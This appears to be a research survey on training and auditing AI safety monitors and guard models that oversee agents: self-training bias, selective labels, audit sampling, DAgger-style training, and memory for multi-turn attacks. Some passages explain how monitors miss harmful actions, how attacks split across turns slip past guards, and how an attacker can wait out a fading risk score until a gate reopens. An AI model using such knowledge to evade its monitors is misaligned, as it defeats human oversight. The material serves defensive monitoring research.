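Sending a monitor's uncertain cases to a better judge helps, but it does not correct the monitor's confident mistakes. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe their company's document classifier, which sends its uncertain cases to a judge and retrains on the judge's labels. In a test on news articles, one round of retraining raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.1% to 71.8%. The published figures also imply that the original classifier was wrong on about 17% of the articles it was confident about, none of which were sent to the judge.

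### Confirmation bias

In pseudo-labelling, a model trains on a small set of examples with true labels and on its own predictions for the rest. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call it confirmation bias when the model learns its own wrong predictions. They found that an image classifier became much more certain of its wrong answers as training went on.

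They tried two remedies. The first guaranteed at least 16 true labels in every batch of 100 training images. The second, mixup, blended pairs of images and their labels. The table gives error rates on a standard ten-class image dataset.

| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
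| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a separate comparison with slightly different settings, a classifier trained only on the true labels had an error rate of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have increased error with 500 true labels and reduced it with 4,000. A working monitor starts far more accurate than these classifiers but may have very few true examples of harmful actions.

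Repeated rounds of retraining can make individual mistakes harder to correct. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, had small language models solve slightly harder problems each round and then train on their own answers. This often worked very well, and one model that began with sums of up to 16 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers. But when a model got 19-digit sums wrong and then trained on those answers, its accuracy on the same sums fell over later rounds.

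These memorized mistakes did not always harm performance on new problems. When Lee and colleagues planted wrong answers in the training data, the models tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Above it, accuracy collapsed in what the researchers call an error avalanche. Wrong answers that resembled the models' own mistakes, such as sums with a digit missing, did more damage than random numbers. A monitor's mistakes probably follow patterns too. For example, it might pass every action that copies personal data into a working folder.

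Lee and colleagues prevented much of the damage by having models vote on answers. They trained five models with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, this raised the share of correct training answers from 31% to 93.3%. Voting works when the models make different mistakes, so it would help less with five monitors that had all learned from the same mislabelled traffic.

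### Guard models that learn from other guard models

Developers already train guard models on labels from other models, although usually not on the guard's own verdicts. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller models on those labels. They tested the models on 6,361 prompts with labels from other sources. The small models did about as well as Llama Guard on adversarial prompts but worse on a cleaner reference set. One wrongly flagged 3.8% of the 600 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard, a difference of only about six prompts. One round of training on another model's labels did little damage here, and the study did not test a second.

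Without independent labels, a test can only measure how often a monitor agrees with the models that labelled the data. *SafeDream* (2026) trains and tests a detector of multi-turn attacks on labels from a majority vote of three classifiers. If at least two of them miss an attack, the test counts the detector as correct for missing it too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains monitors to predict Llama Guard's label from a model's internal activity, so a monitor with a perfect score would repeat Llama Guard's mistakes.

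There may be many such mistakes. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that the three guards it used as labellers often disagreed about the same item. In *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of a guard's original training labels, mostly by clearing items that the labels had marked as violations.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more careful process. Several Qwen models voted on each label, and the developers checked the results against human labels. The F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect labeller, was above 0.9. The developers also split the data in two and used models trained on each half to relabel the other, so no model relabelled its own training examples. This can remove scattered errors, but not a blind spot that affects both halves.

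### What a gate never finds out

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Data from a gating monitor has the same gap. If the monitor blocks a harmless action, the action never runs, so no result shows that the verdict was wrong. But if it passes a harmful one, somebody may later notice the damage, such as deleted files or leaked salaries.

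Corrections from incidents mostly add misses (harmful actions the monitor allowed) to the training data, which could make each new version stricter. Users can object to a wrong denial, but they may never hear of it, since OpenAI found that the agent usually finds another acceptable way to do the job. Many misses also stay hidden, because a supplier who receives a salary table by mistake, for example, might not mention it. A passive monitor avoids the gap in the data caused by blocking, since it lets every action go ahead and the results can be observed.

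The problem is in one respect less severe for monitors than for courts, because a person can often tell from the transcript that a blocked action was harmless, while nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judging a blocked action is harder when the harm depends on the action's result, as with running an unfamiliar script.

The bail researchers use the differences between decision-makers. A developer with a strict gate and a lenient one could do something similar, by observing what happens when the lenient gate allows actions that the strict gate would block. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead proposes learning from decisions that experts make consistently, if that consistency comes from expertise. This would be risky with a monitor's verdicts, since a blind spot also produces consistent verdicts.

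### Looking where harm has already turned up

Human review can reinforce a monitor's blind spots if reviewers look mainly where they have found harm before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for police patrols, using a model in which coloured balls are drawn from an urn. The same model can describe a review team that has time to check either file deletions or uploads each day, but not both.

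The urn starts with one ball for each kind of action. Every day the team draws a ball, checks that kind of action and puts the ball back. If it finds a harmful case, it adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose deletions and uploads are equally dangerous, but the first three harmful cases happen to be uploads:

| Harmful cases found | Deletion balls | Upload balls | Chance of checking uploads next |
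|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The first three cases have a 50% chance of all being of one kind, compared with 25% if the team tossed a coin each day. The share of checks that goes to uploads eventually settles at a random value, and with this starting urn, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The team therefore never learns that the two kinds are equally dangerous.

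Ensign and colleagues prove that if a check finds harm 10% of the time for deletions and 11% for uploads, uploads eventually take up all the checks. This can take extremely long. In a simple approximation that starts from equal counts, the number of deletion balls in the urn has to grow about 3.5 billionfold before uploads get 90% of the checks. In practice, early luck matters much more than this difference in rates. The runaway can be faster when old records expire. In the researchers' simulations with data from Oakland, where records did expire, the urn sent every patrol to an area that should have received 56.7% of them.

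Outside reports help a great deal. If they arrive at the true rates and count as much as the team's own discoveries, uploads get 53.6% of the checks under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52.4%. For a monitor, these reports would be incidents and complaints. They are unlikely to arrive at the true rates because some harms are easier to notice than others.

The team can remove the bias by weighting each harmful action it finds by one divided by the chance of checking that type of action. If it checks uploads on 80% of days and deletions on 20%, a harmful deletion counts four times as much as a harmful upload. The urn is a crude model of a monitor, which learns from the content of actions as well as from counts, but the same weights can correct a biased sample of training data.

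### Does repeated retraining settle down?

A gate also affects what agents attempt, so installing a new version changes the data for the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can shift when the model's parameters change, so a small change to the model must cause only a small change in the data. The training loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change.

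Retraining may never settle on one model. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Similarly, if a gate blocks an attack so reliably that attackers stop trying it, the next training set contains no examples of the attack, and the retrained gate may let it through.

The theorem does not cover most gates. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that decisions based on a threshold often make the data change abruptly, and neural networks do not have the kind of loss that the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some neural network losses under different assumptions about the data. Even if retraining converges, the monitor could settle on a stable set of wrong verdicts.

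### Random audits and a fixed test set

The best remedy is for an independent labeller, either a person or an unrelated model, to check a random sample of all the monitor's verdicts, including confident approvals and denials. The labeller should not see the monitor's verdict, because seeing a wrong label made GPT-4.1 less accurate in the compliance experiment.

A simple random sample finds few misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions with 17 misses, an audit of 1,000 actions would find at least one miss only about 16% of the time.

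The developer can audit suspicious actions more often, provided that every action has some chance of selection. If action $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of being in the audit, and $y_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it uses the same weights that correct the urn.

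A second model can help choose the suspicious actions. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains small probes to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On one dataset, the method recovered 29% of the unsafe items that a guard called WildGuard had missed. Suppose a probe did equally well here and placed 5 of the 17 misses in a group of 1,000 suspicious actions. The developer audits the whole group, plus a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 actions. The five misses count once each, and any miss in the random sample counts 99 times. The estimated total would be 5 misses about 89% of the time and at least 104 otherwise. This estimate is right on average, but the developer would need many such audits to learn the miss rate.

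Even so, the five misses are valuable for training. They need their weights there too, or the new version would overestimate how common harmful actions are. The results of Arazo and colleagues suggest including some audited labels in every training batch so that the monitor's own labels do not swamp them. The labeller can judge a blocked action from the transcript or by running it in an isolated copy of the environment.

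Checking each new version of the monitor on a fixed test set that the monitor never labels or trains on can stop a bad version from going into use. Răduță and colleagues tested this check by mislabeling 60% of the training examples in one important class. The new classifier's F1 score on that class fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the check blocked it. They did not test whether the check would catch a slow decline over many rounds of retraining. Such a decline could easily go unnoticed with a test set as small as Anthropic's 52 harmful actions.

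Audits can supply the test set with harmful actions that the monitor missed. As attacks change, the developer can put newly audited cases in a second test set and leave the first unchanged, so that the developer can still test every version of the monitor on the same cases.

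## Can training on its own histories stop a monitor from drifting?

Training a passive monitor on its own histories can probably stop it from drifting, but no published study appears to have tried this. During training, the developer would show the monitor its own earlier verdicts, including the mistakes, and teach it to give the correct verdict on the next action anyway. Researchers have trained game-playing policies, text generators and coding agents in similar ways. The method takes little extra work for a passive monitor because the developer can reuse old labels, but a gating monitor needs new runs of the agent, with new labels.

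### How DAgger works

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for policies, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy performs the task. The expert may take over at random steps, with a probability that shrinks towards zero in later rounds.
2. The expert gives the correct action for every state visited, whoever was in control.
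3. The developer adds these examples to those from all earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a new policy on the whole collection.

In the simplest version, the expert acts alone in the first round and never takes over again. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In a racing game, a policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how much data it had, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added these positions to the training data, along with how to escape them.

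The theory treats each round as one step of an online learning problem. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that acts in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. A learning method has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N, \qquad \epsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi), \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

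The left side is the average loss of the policies on the states they visit themselves. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so at least one has a loss of no more than $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. That is the loss in the earlier bound of $uT\epsilon$. After roughly $uT$ rounds, the best policy satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

The guarantee is weak if no single policy performs well on all the collected states, because $\epsilon_N$ is then large. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. DAgger is therefore still a sensible way to train a monitor built on a language model, but this guarantee does not apply to it.

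### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a similar remedy for text generators that needs no expert. During training, a coin flip before each token decides whether the model reads the real previous token or one it has produced itself. The chance $q_i$ of reading the real token starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. One of their schedules is

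$$q_i = \frac{k}{k + \exp(i/k)},$$

where $i$ counts training steps and $k$ sets the pace. With $k = 1{,}000$, the model reads real tokens almost all the time at first and half the time after about 6,900 steps. The other two schedules fall linearly and exponentially.

In image captioning, scheduled sampling, which replaces some real tokens in the training input with the model's own, raised the BLEU-4 score (a measure of overlap with human captions) from 28.8 to 30.6. When the model was given only its own tokens as input from the start of training, the score fell to 11.2, because an untrained model writes nonsense. Replacing real tokens with random words gave 29.2, so some of the benefit came from training on imperfect input.

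Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that scheduled sampling teaches the model the wrong thing. It keeps the next word of the original text as the target even when the model has changed the words before it, whereas in DAgger the expert gives a new answer for each altered state.

Suppose half the training texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". The model is training on "Los Angeles" but produces "New" as the first word. The target is still "Angeles", so the model learns that "Angeles" can follow "New". If its first words have the right frequencies, the ideal prediction under this training is

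$$q\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-q)\,P(x_2).$$

The model should follow "New" with "Angeles" 25% of the time when $q = 0.5$ and half the time when $q = 0$, because the first word then carries no information about the target. Huszár shows that the ideal model at $q = 0$ ignores the preceding words and learns only which words are common at each position, however much data it has. He suspects that scheduled sampling did well in practice because training stopped before the model reached that ideal. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the objection but notes that the method clearly made generated sequences more robust, so ordinary teacher forcing does have a weakness to fix.

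### Why a passive monitor can keep its old labels

The objection does not apply to a passive monitor that reads the whole transcript, because the monitor's earlier judgments do not affect what the agent did. Changing "New" to "Los" changes which word should come next, but changing "action 2: safe" to "action 2: unsafe" does not change whether the email to the supplier is harmful, so the email's label remains correct. This argument and the training procedures below are analysis rather than published results.

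In symbols, let $x_{1:t}$ be the transcript up to action $t$, $v_{1:t-1}$ the monitor's earlier verdicts, and $y_t$ the correct label. The monitor derived its verdicts from the transcript, so they contain no further information about the label:

$$P(y_t \mid x_{1:t},\, v_{1:t-1}) = P(y_t \mid x_{1:t}).$$

Training a passive monitor with its own past verdicts in the input history therefore has the right target. Using correct verdicts instead is riskier, because a human labeller may have known things that the transcript does not show. The monitor learns to rely on those labels, and when deployed it relies just as heavily on its own verdicts. The reverse was true for text generation, where the real history was sound training data and the model's own output distorted the target.

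The training procedure could be:

1. Collect transcripts with a correct label for every action, and train a first version without any earlier verdicts in its input.
2. Run the monitor through each transcript from start to finish, keeping its verdicts in its input.
3. Pair each of these inputs with the existing label for that action.
4. Add the pairs to those from earlier rounds and train a new version.
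5. Repeat, and keep the version with the fewest errors in a closed-loop test on other transcripts.

In the five-action example, the correct labels are safe, unsafe, safe, safe and unsafe. The first version of the monitor labels the copying of the salary table safe, so its input at step five includes "action 2: safe". The correct label for the email is still "unsafe", which gives the developer a training example of recovering from that mistake. If the second version flags the copying, its input at step five includes "action 2: unsafe", and the target for the email is again "unsafe". With both examples in the collection, the monitor can't predict the email's label from the earlier verdict and has to use the salary table's destination.

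The possible gain from this training depends on how many misses the monitor's earlier wrong verdicts cause. With the invented rates used earlier, wrong verdicts on the copying raised the miss rate for the email from 5% to 8.5%, so making them harmless would lower it by 3.5 percentage points. A developer whose monitor misses 17% of harmful actions for other reasons might prevent more misses by fixing those problems.

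Recovery examples also become scarcer as the monitor improves. From 1,000 transcripts like the salary example, a monitor that misses the copying 10% of the time produces 100 useful histories, while one that misses it 2% of the time produces 20. It helps to keep histories from earlier rounds and to replay each transcript several times if the monitor's verdicts vary between runs.

The replay has to run in order, because the monitor can't judge the fifth action until it has produced the first four verdicts. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) identifies the same bottleneck in text generation. The bottleneck matters less for a monitor, because the developer can replay thousands of transcripts at once.

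A monitor that writes a rationale with each verdict also needs a new rationale when its history changes, and the old labels don't supply one. Another problem arises if the monitor has lost part of the transcript, so that an old verdict adds information. The labels are still correct, but the weight the monitor should give the verdict depends on how reliable the version that wrote it was. Training on histories from early, less reliable versions would then teach the monitor to give too little weight to verdicts from the current version.

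### Evidence from handwriting and speech

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a classifier that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the image of the current letter and its own guess at the previous one. This task is much like passive monitoring because a wrong guess did not change the next image or its label. The classifier got 82% of letters right without the previous guess, 83.6% when it trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. Training on its own guesses therefore more than doubled the benefit of using the previous letter. The previous letter helped because it gave the classifier information that the current image lacked. A monitor that can reread the whole transcript has less to gain from its old verdicts.

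Bengio and colleagues ran a similar test on speech. Their model labelled each short slice of a recording based on the sound and the previous label. Consecutive slices usually have the same label, much as consecutive actions are usually all safe.

| Previous labels during training | Error with correct previous labels | Error with its own |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 90% correct, falling to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
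| 50% correct, falling to none | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| 25% correct, falling to none | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The two columns come from different sets of recordings, but that can't explain the very large difference in the first row. A developer who looked only at the open-loop results would have chosen the worst model. Bengio and colleagues think this model relied too much on the previous label and too little on the sound, which is the inertia seen in driving policies.

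The model that always trained on its own labels seems to have learned to ignore them. That stopped its errors from compounding, but the previous label may have been useless to begin with, and Bengio and colleagues did not test a model without it. Anyone who trains a monitor on its own histories should compare it with a stateless version, since the two may behave the same way while the trained monitor uses more compute.

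### Why a gate needs new runs

For a gating monitor, an earlier verdict can change the correct label for a later action. Suppose the first version of a gate approves the copying, and the developer records the run and labels the email "unsafe". The second version blocks the copying. The agent still writes the report, compresses the folder and sends the email, but the email is now harmless because the archive contains no salaries. If the developer replayed the old run with "action 2: denied" in the history and kept the old label, the gate would learn to raise a false alarm. Huszár's objection applies here too, because the label no longer fits the altered history.

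The agent might also respond to the denial by pasting the salary figures into the report, an action that does not appear in the old recording at all. The procedure for a gate therefore has to be closer to the original DAgger:

1. Run a live agent with the current gate in an isolated environment, using invented data, since the gate will approve some harmful actions.
2. Have a labeller judge every action the agent proposes, including those the gate blocks, without seeing the gate's verdicts.
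3. Add each input and its label to the collection and train a new version.
4. Run the agent again with the new version.

In early rounds, the labeller's decision can sometimes replace the gate's, so that a poor gate does not derail every run. A recorded run stays valid up to the first verdict that the new version of the gate changes. If the developer can restore the environment to that point, only the actions after it need new labels.

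### Results from coding agents

Recent work on coding agents shows that DAgger can help large language models, at least when the models themselves take the actions. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to fix software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was picked at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns fell over time. The student learned from the teacher's preferred action at every turn, including turns when the student acted. The table shows the share of 466 bugs that each model fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test.

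| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Reinforcement learning used a smaller set of 293 tasks, so its low scores are not a fair comparison. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Because the student also trains on its own histories this way, DAgger's lead over this method probably comes from the teacher's help during the runs. DAgger's gains over imitation, 4.4 and 6.4 points, are better evidence of the value of a student's own histories. With 466 bugs, the margin of error on each gain is nearly six points if the two results being compared are independent, so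 only the 6.4-point gain exceeds it.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's choices differed from the teacher's, as a reverse KL divergence, in situations the student had reached on its own. With imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is more direct evidence that training on the student's own histories reduced covariate shift.

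In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler scheme in which the student began each task and an expert model took over at a random turn within the first 30. The team kept only runs that passed the software's tests. A 32-billion-parameter student fixed 31.2% of the bugs before this training, 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs, and 40.0% after training on 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected ones. In a more closely matched comparison, a student trained on an even mix of 1,922 expert and corrected runs fixed 23 more of the 500 bugs than one trained on 2,000 expert runs.

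For the larger student, these gains depended on which parts of a run it learned to reproduce. Lauffer and colleagues normally trained each student only on the expert's turns, with the student's own turns as input. When they trained the larger student on both, its score fell from 40% to 31.8%, hardly better than before training, even though every run they trained it on had ended in success. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter student did equally well either way. The equivalent precaution for a monitor is to use its old verdicts as input but never as training targets.

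A coding agent's mistakes change the files it works with, so the agent in these experiments resembles a gate more than a passive monitor. The experiments also measure task completion rather than the accuracy of individual judgments.

### Training with planted mistakes

A developer could plant mistakes in a monitor's history instead of waiting for the monitor to make them. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pigeonholing* with models that answer questions. They first showed that wrong answers in a conversation can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When GPT-4.1 saw two earlier wrong answers to a spatial reasoning problem, presented as its own, its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 79.3%.

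They then trained three small models by reinforcement learning, with wrong answers planted in the conversation and a reward for answering correctly anyway. In tests with three planted mistakes, average accuracy was 43% higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The benefit varied greatly. Gemma 2 2B's average on social reasoning rose from 24.8% to 62.8%, while Qwen3-4B's on logical reasoning stayed at about 58%.

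Little of this carried over to mistakes that the models made themselves. When each model attempted a question three times and could see its previous answers, training with planted mistakes improved the three models' results by one, eight and one percentage points on hard science questions, and by zero, one and two points on social questions. Nam and colleagues explain that the training restores an ability the model already has, but a model often gets a question wrong because it lacks the ability. Planted mistakes, by contrast, also fall on easy questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

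A monitor may benefit more, because it moves on to a new action after a mistake. It might misjudge the copying of the salary table, which is a hard case, and still be able to recognize the email as harmful if its old verdict did not bias it. Even so, the developer should test the monitor on mistakes it made itself. The developer should also avoid planting too many wrong verdicts in the training history, because the monitor can then learn to contradict its last verdict, which is nearly always correct in real use.

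### Guard models that come close

Several guard models use parts of this approach. *SentGuard* (2026) trains a guard to check a response while another model is still writing it. Training starts with complete responses and then moves to partial ones, which are what the guard reads in use. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains guards on complete records of an agent's work, with one label per record. Neither method includes the guard's earlier verdicts in the input.

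Other guards are trained on their own output, but only within a single judgment. *DynaGuard* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward a guard for the reasoning and label it produces about a conversation. *RePolicy* (2026) rewards a guard for choosing the right safety policy and then reaching the right verdict. Either method could probably be extended to histories of several verdicts. Rewarding only the final label would remove the need for a new rationale each time the history changes.

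### Labels, rare harms and changing agents

Labeling takes the most work when training a gate this way. Ten rounds of 1,000 live runs, with 50 proposed actions in each run, would need up to 500,000 labels. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes an earlier method, SafeDAgger, which trains a second model to predict when the learner will stray too far from the expert and consults the expert only then. A similar model could select which of a gate's verdicts to check, but it would miss mistakes that neither model marks as uncertain.

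Paying for new expert labels may not always be worthwhile. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, a learner that can query the expert during training has no general advantage over behaviour cloning with log loss. They still expect advantages in practice, for instance when the learner can't represent the expert's policy exactly. For a gate, it would make sense to compare DAgger with labelling more ordinary transcripts on the same budget. A passive monitor needs no new labels, so training it on its own histories risks wasting only computing time.

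Neither procedure creates harmful cases, and ordinary traffic rarely contains a miss followed by another harmful action in the same session, so the developer would have to write synthetic attacks with several harmful steps. Such data varies in how well it represents real attacks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that its guard, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached an AUROC of 0.919 on conversations written by people. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 1.0 on the synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on the human-written ones.

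Training a monitor on its own histories can teach it to disregard a bad verdict only if the labeller labels that case correctly. As with retraining, a labeller that shares the monitor's blind spots doesn't help. The labeller may well be another language model, as in *FreoStream* (2026), where GPT-4o wrote the safety reasoning that the guard learned from.

The training data goes out of date. Lauffer and colleagues note that a student's recorded turns become less typical of it as training changes the student, and the same would be true of a monitor's recorded verdicts. For a passive monitor, the developer can replay the transcripts with the new version of the monitor. A gate's data also depends on how the agent reacts to a denial. If a new agent tries three workarounds where the old one gave up, the gate will face histories that were not in its training data, and the developer will need new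 runs even if the gate has not changed.

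## What should a monitor carry from one judgment to the next?

A monitor should usually carry forward evidence of what the agent did, but not its own verdicts. Evidence lets the monitor connect steps that look harmless on their own, while a verdict mostly repeats what the monitor could work out again from that evidence. No published experiment appears to have compared all the options on the same transcripts, so this advice is based on separate tests of different designs and some arithmetic.

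### The case for memory

Attackers can spread a harmful request over several messages so that none of them looks dangerous. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built a monitor for such attacks that carries a hidden vector through the conversation. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and a recurrent network then updates the vector:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t\odot(c_t - h_{t-1}).$$

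The network computes the candidate $c_t$ from the new message and the old vector, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old entry the candidate replaces. The final classifier takes both $h_t$ and $e_t$ as input, so it can catch a blatant attack without relying on the memory.

The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

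| Monitor | F1 | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 83% | 86% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 60% | 76% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 55% | 81% |
| DeBERTa v3 Prompt Injection | 0.62 | 61% | 62% |
| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 36% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 42% | 65% |
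| Amazon's guardrail | 0.38 | 40% | 36% |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 11% | 62% |

DeepContext's memory may account for only part of its large lead. It also did best on single-message attacks, where it had no earlier turns to draw on, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. Its training set of 437,058 conversations included other samples from three of the test sources. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations (a median of seven turns against four), which would favour any monitor whose risk estimate rises with every turn. Albrethsen and colleagues do not report results for the same network without the carried vector, which would have shown how much the memory contributes.

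Giving a guard the whole conversation did not have the same effect. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with only the last five turns. The other three language models in this comparison also did no better with the full conversation. This fits the earlier evidence that harmless text dilutes the harmful part.

Wu and colleagues use two propositions to support keeping safety state across an agent's runs. The main one assumes that an attack and a harmless episode produce the same sequences of monitor inputs, including any old material the agent recalls, with the same probabilities. Every monitor must then raise the alarm equally often in both, because it computes its output from those inputs. A monitor that catches 95% of the attacks would also flag 95% of the harmless episodes. But if some evidence outside those inputs always distinguishes the two, a monitor that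 checks that evidence can catch every attack without a false alarm.

The assumption is hard to satisfy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that resetting a monitor does not satisfy it, because the agent's own memory may bring earlier parts of an attack back into the monitor's input. Where the assumption holds, remembering old inputs would not help, since anything the monitor computes from them, including a list of its past verdicts, has the same distribution in both cases. The proposition therefore supports giving the monitor more evidence, such as a record that somebody rejected the same request in an earlier run.

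The second proposition concerns their risk score when it fades by a factor $\gamma$ with each run. Suppose a piece of evidence raises the score to $\rho$, and a gate blocks certain actions while the score is at least $\theta$. If the attacker then does nothing suspicious, the gate reopens after

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(\rho/\theta)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

runs, however long the agent goes on working. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the score is 0.56 after one quiet run and 0.39 after two, so $k^*$ is 2. Wu and colleagues tested these values on 200 attacks for each waiting time. The table shows the share that succeeded.

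| Quiet runs before the attack | Score resets each run | Score fades | Score never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

A score that never fades can let an attacker keep the system from finishing its tasks. When an attacker tried only to trip the permanent setting, the full system did not complete the whole task list in any episode. Wu and colleagues therefore want an explicit, authenticated way to clear the score for particular actions.

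The fixed rules make the score permanent for clear violations, such as a rejected request resubmitted without new authorization. A high risk estimate alone still fades, and a reviewer's uncertainty is never counted in the score. This keeps one doubtful model judgment from locking the agent out indefinitely.

### How a mistake leaves each design

Suppose again that a monitor wrongly approves the copying of the salary table and later judges the email to the supplier. How likely it is to recover from the first mistake depends on what it kept from that earlier judgment.

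| What the monitor carries | What remains of the mistake at the email | How the mistake can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it reads only the current action | Nothing, but the salary table is out of sight | It leaves at once |
| Nothing; it rereads the raw transcript | Nothing, unless the transcript reveals an approval | The monitor judges the copying again |
| Extracted evidence without a verdict | Nothing if the list mentions the table; a gap if it does not | Another pass over the transcript fills the gap |
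| A numerical score | Too little suspicion | New evidence outweighs the old score |
| A verdict with its rationale | An argument that the copying was harmless | The monitor rejects its own argument |
| A hidden vector | An unknown trace | Later inputs overwrite it |

Rereading the raw transcript gives the monitor the best chance to correct itself, but it takes a lot of compute and exposes the monitor to dilution. A list of evidence is much shorter. One entry might be "step 2: copied salary table into working folder; user did not mention salaries". The entry contains no judgment about whether the copying was safe, and the step number lets the monitor check it against the transcript.

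Extracting facts still requires judgment about which ones are relevant. A monitor that sees nothing wrong with the copying may leave it off the list, and that omission is harder to notice than a wrong verdict. One precaution is to use fixed rules to record certain facts, such as every sensitive file the agent opens and every outside address it contacts. The session memory in *NEXUS* worked partly this way.

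A numerical score is easy to inspect and reset, but it does not record the reasons behind it. If a monitor carries forward a suspicion score of 0.1, the score doesn't indicate whether it already accounts for the salary table, so the monitor may overlook the table or count it twice. A rationale preserves the reasons, which helps a person who audits the monitor. The developer can log the rationale for audits without putting it in the next prompt. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, receives its old rationales as input.

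A hidden vector is the hardest kind of memory to correct. DeepContext's network can learn to discard old information, but if it has learned to discard too little, a developer cannot find and delete the entry for the salary table. Resetting the vector also removes information the network correctly kept.

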